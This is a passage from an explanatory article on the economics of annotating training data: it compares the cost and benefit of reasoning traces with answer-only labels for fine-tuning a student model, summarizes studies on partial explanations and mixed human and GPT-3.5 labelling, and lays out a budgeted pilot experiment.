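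One way to judge the gain is to divide the cost of the traces by the number of errors they prevent. Suppose traces for the 500 cases cost 20 dollars each, or 10,000 dollars in total, and doctors will use the model 50,000 times. A gain of 6 points prevents 3,000 errors, which comes to 3.33 dollars per error. A gain of 1.1 points prevents 550, or about 18 dollars per error. Whether either cost is acceptable depends on how serious the errors are.

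When the set of questions is fixed, it is also more attractive to collect several teacher traces for each one, as Ho and colleagues did, or to try self-generated traces, which need no further annotation. Both options require computation, which is available even when new cases are not.

### Traces for part of the data

A developer does not have to choose between traces for every question and traces for none. With $n$ questions and traces for $m$ of them, the total cost is $nc + mt$. At the earlier prices of 1 dollar and 2 dollars, each of the following costs 6,000 dollars:

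| Questions with answers | Of these, with traces | Cost of answers | Cost of traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 dollars | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 dollars | 2,000 dollars |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 dollars | 4,000 dollars |

If the first traces are the most useful, the middle option could be the most accurate. Boizard and colleagues found a similar result when a quarter to a half of their examples included reasoning, but their datasets were far larger.

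Joshi, Chan and colleagues tested partial highlighting on the full SST training set. They added highlights only to reviews in which no word strongly affected the original model's output. On the set of long film reviews, the model scored 89.8% when trained without highlights, 95.5% with highlights on every training review, 96.5% with highlights on the chosen 5%, and 92.4% with highlights on a random 5%. This suggests that a few well-chosen explanations can be enough.

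But highlighting a chosen 50% gave only 93.5%, and it is unclear why more highlights did worse. On tests of specific language skills, such as handling negation and typos, only the fully highlighted set beat training without highlights. The best share of data to explain may therefore depend on the task.

Zhang and colleagues combined expensive and cheap annotation differently, with people supplying 200 of 1,000 answer labels and GPT-3.5 supplying the other 800. In each round, their method picked a varied set of questions and sent people those for which the student's predictions were least certain. GPT-3.5 labelled the rest, with similar human-labelled examples in its prompt. The table shows the student's scores after training on different sets of labels. The headline score is F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and the medical score is accuracy.

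| Labels from people | Labels from GPT-3.5 | News headlines | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 65.8 | 48.8 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 72.8 | 48.0 |
| 200 | 800 | 81.1 | 68.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | **81.9** | **80.2** |

The mixture almost matched 1,000 human labels on headlines but fell 12 points short on the medical questions, where GPT-3.5 was often wrong. The "human" labels came with the datasets, so the experiment did not measure how long people take to label examples.

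A similar arrangement might work for traces. Specialists would write traces for a few difficult questions, and a teacher model would use those as examples when generating the rest. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. It is most promising when the teacher model is already competent in the subject and mainly needs examples of good traces.

### Running a pilot

Published ratios come from other tasks, models and prices, so a developer should measure the ratio before spending a lot on annotation. Zhang and colleagues also recommend running a small pilot first. A pilot can test the break-even rule by spending the same amount on each method. If $t = 2c$, this means comparing 250 examples with traces to 750 with answers alone, then 500 to 1,500.

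1. Set aside about 1,000 test questions, which need answers but no traces. At 80% accuracy, a test of this size has a margin of about 2.5 points. If the model will face unfamiliar data, include some of that too.
2. Have annotators answer and explain 500 questions, and have others answer 1,000 more without explaining them. Record the minutes and the payments for each group. Give both groups some of the same questions, because people may answer more carefully when they have to explain themselves.
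3. Train the student on 250 and 500 examples with traces, and on 250, 500, 750 and 1,500 with answers alone. Choose the learning rate and the number of passes separately for each method and size, using questions outside the test set. Repeat each run at least three times with different random subsets where possible.
4. Record the accuracy of every run, the number of tokens the student writes per question, and the share of its responses that it fails to finish. If the student could already reason, test it on an unrelated task as well, in case fine-tuning has damaged that ability.
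5. Try the cheaper alternatives on the same questions: a teacher's traces, traces placed after the answer, and the student's own successful traces. For a teacher, count the failed attempts and the minutes that people spend checking.

If 250 examples with traces work better than 750 with answers alone, and 500 work better than 1,500, traces are the better purchase before counting running costs. If answers alone work better both times, they are the better purchase at this scale. A split result shows how the comparison changes as the dataset grows. For instance, if traces do better at the smaller budget but worse at the larger one, buying traces for the whole dataset would be a mistake. Differences of less than about 3 points could easily be due to chance, so a developer who sees only such differences may prefer the method that is cheaper to run.

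The runs at 250 and 500 examples also compare the methods on equal numbers of questions, which is the comparison that matters if questions later run out.

At 1 dollar for a question with its answer and 2 dollars for a trace, this pilot costs 3,500 dollars: 1,500 for the 500 questions with traces, 1,000 for the other training questions and 1,000 for the test set. That is too much if a project could save at most 5,000 dollars. But the training examples remain useful whichever method works better, and any careful project needs a test set. If the developer would have bought all the questions anyway, the pilot adds only 1,000 dollars in annotation costs, for the traces.
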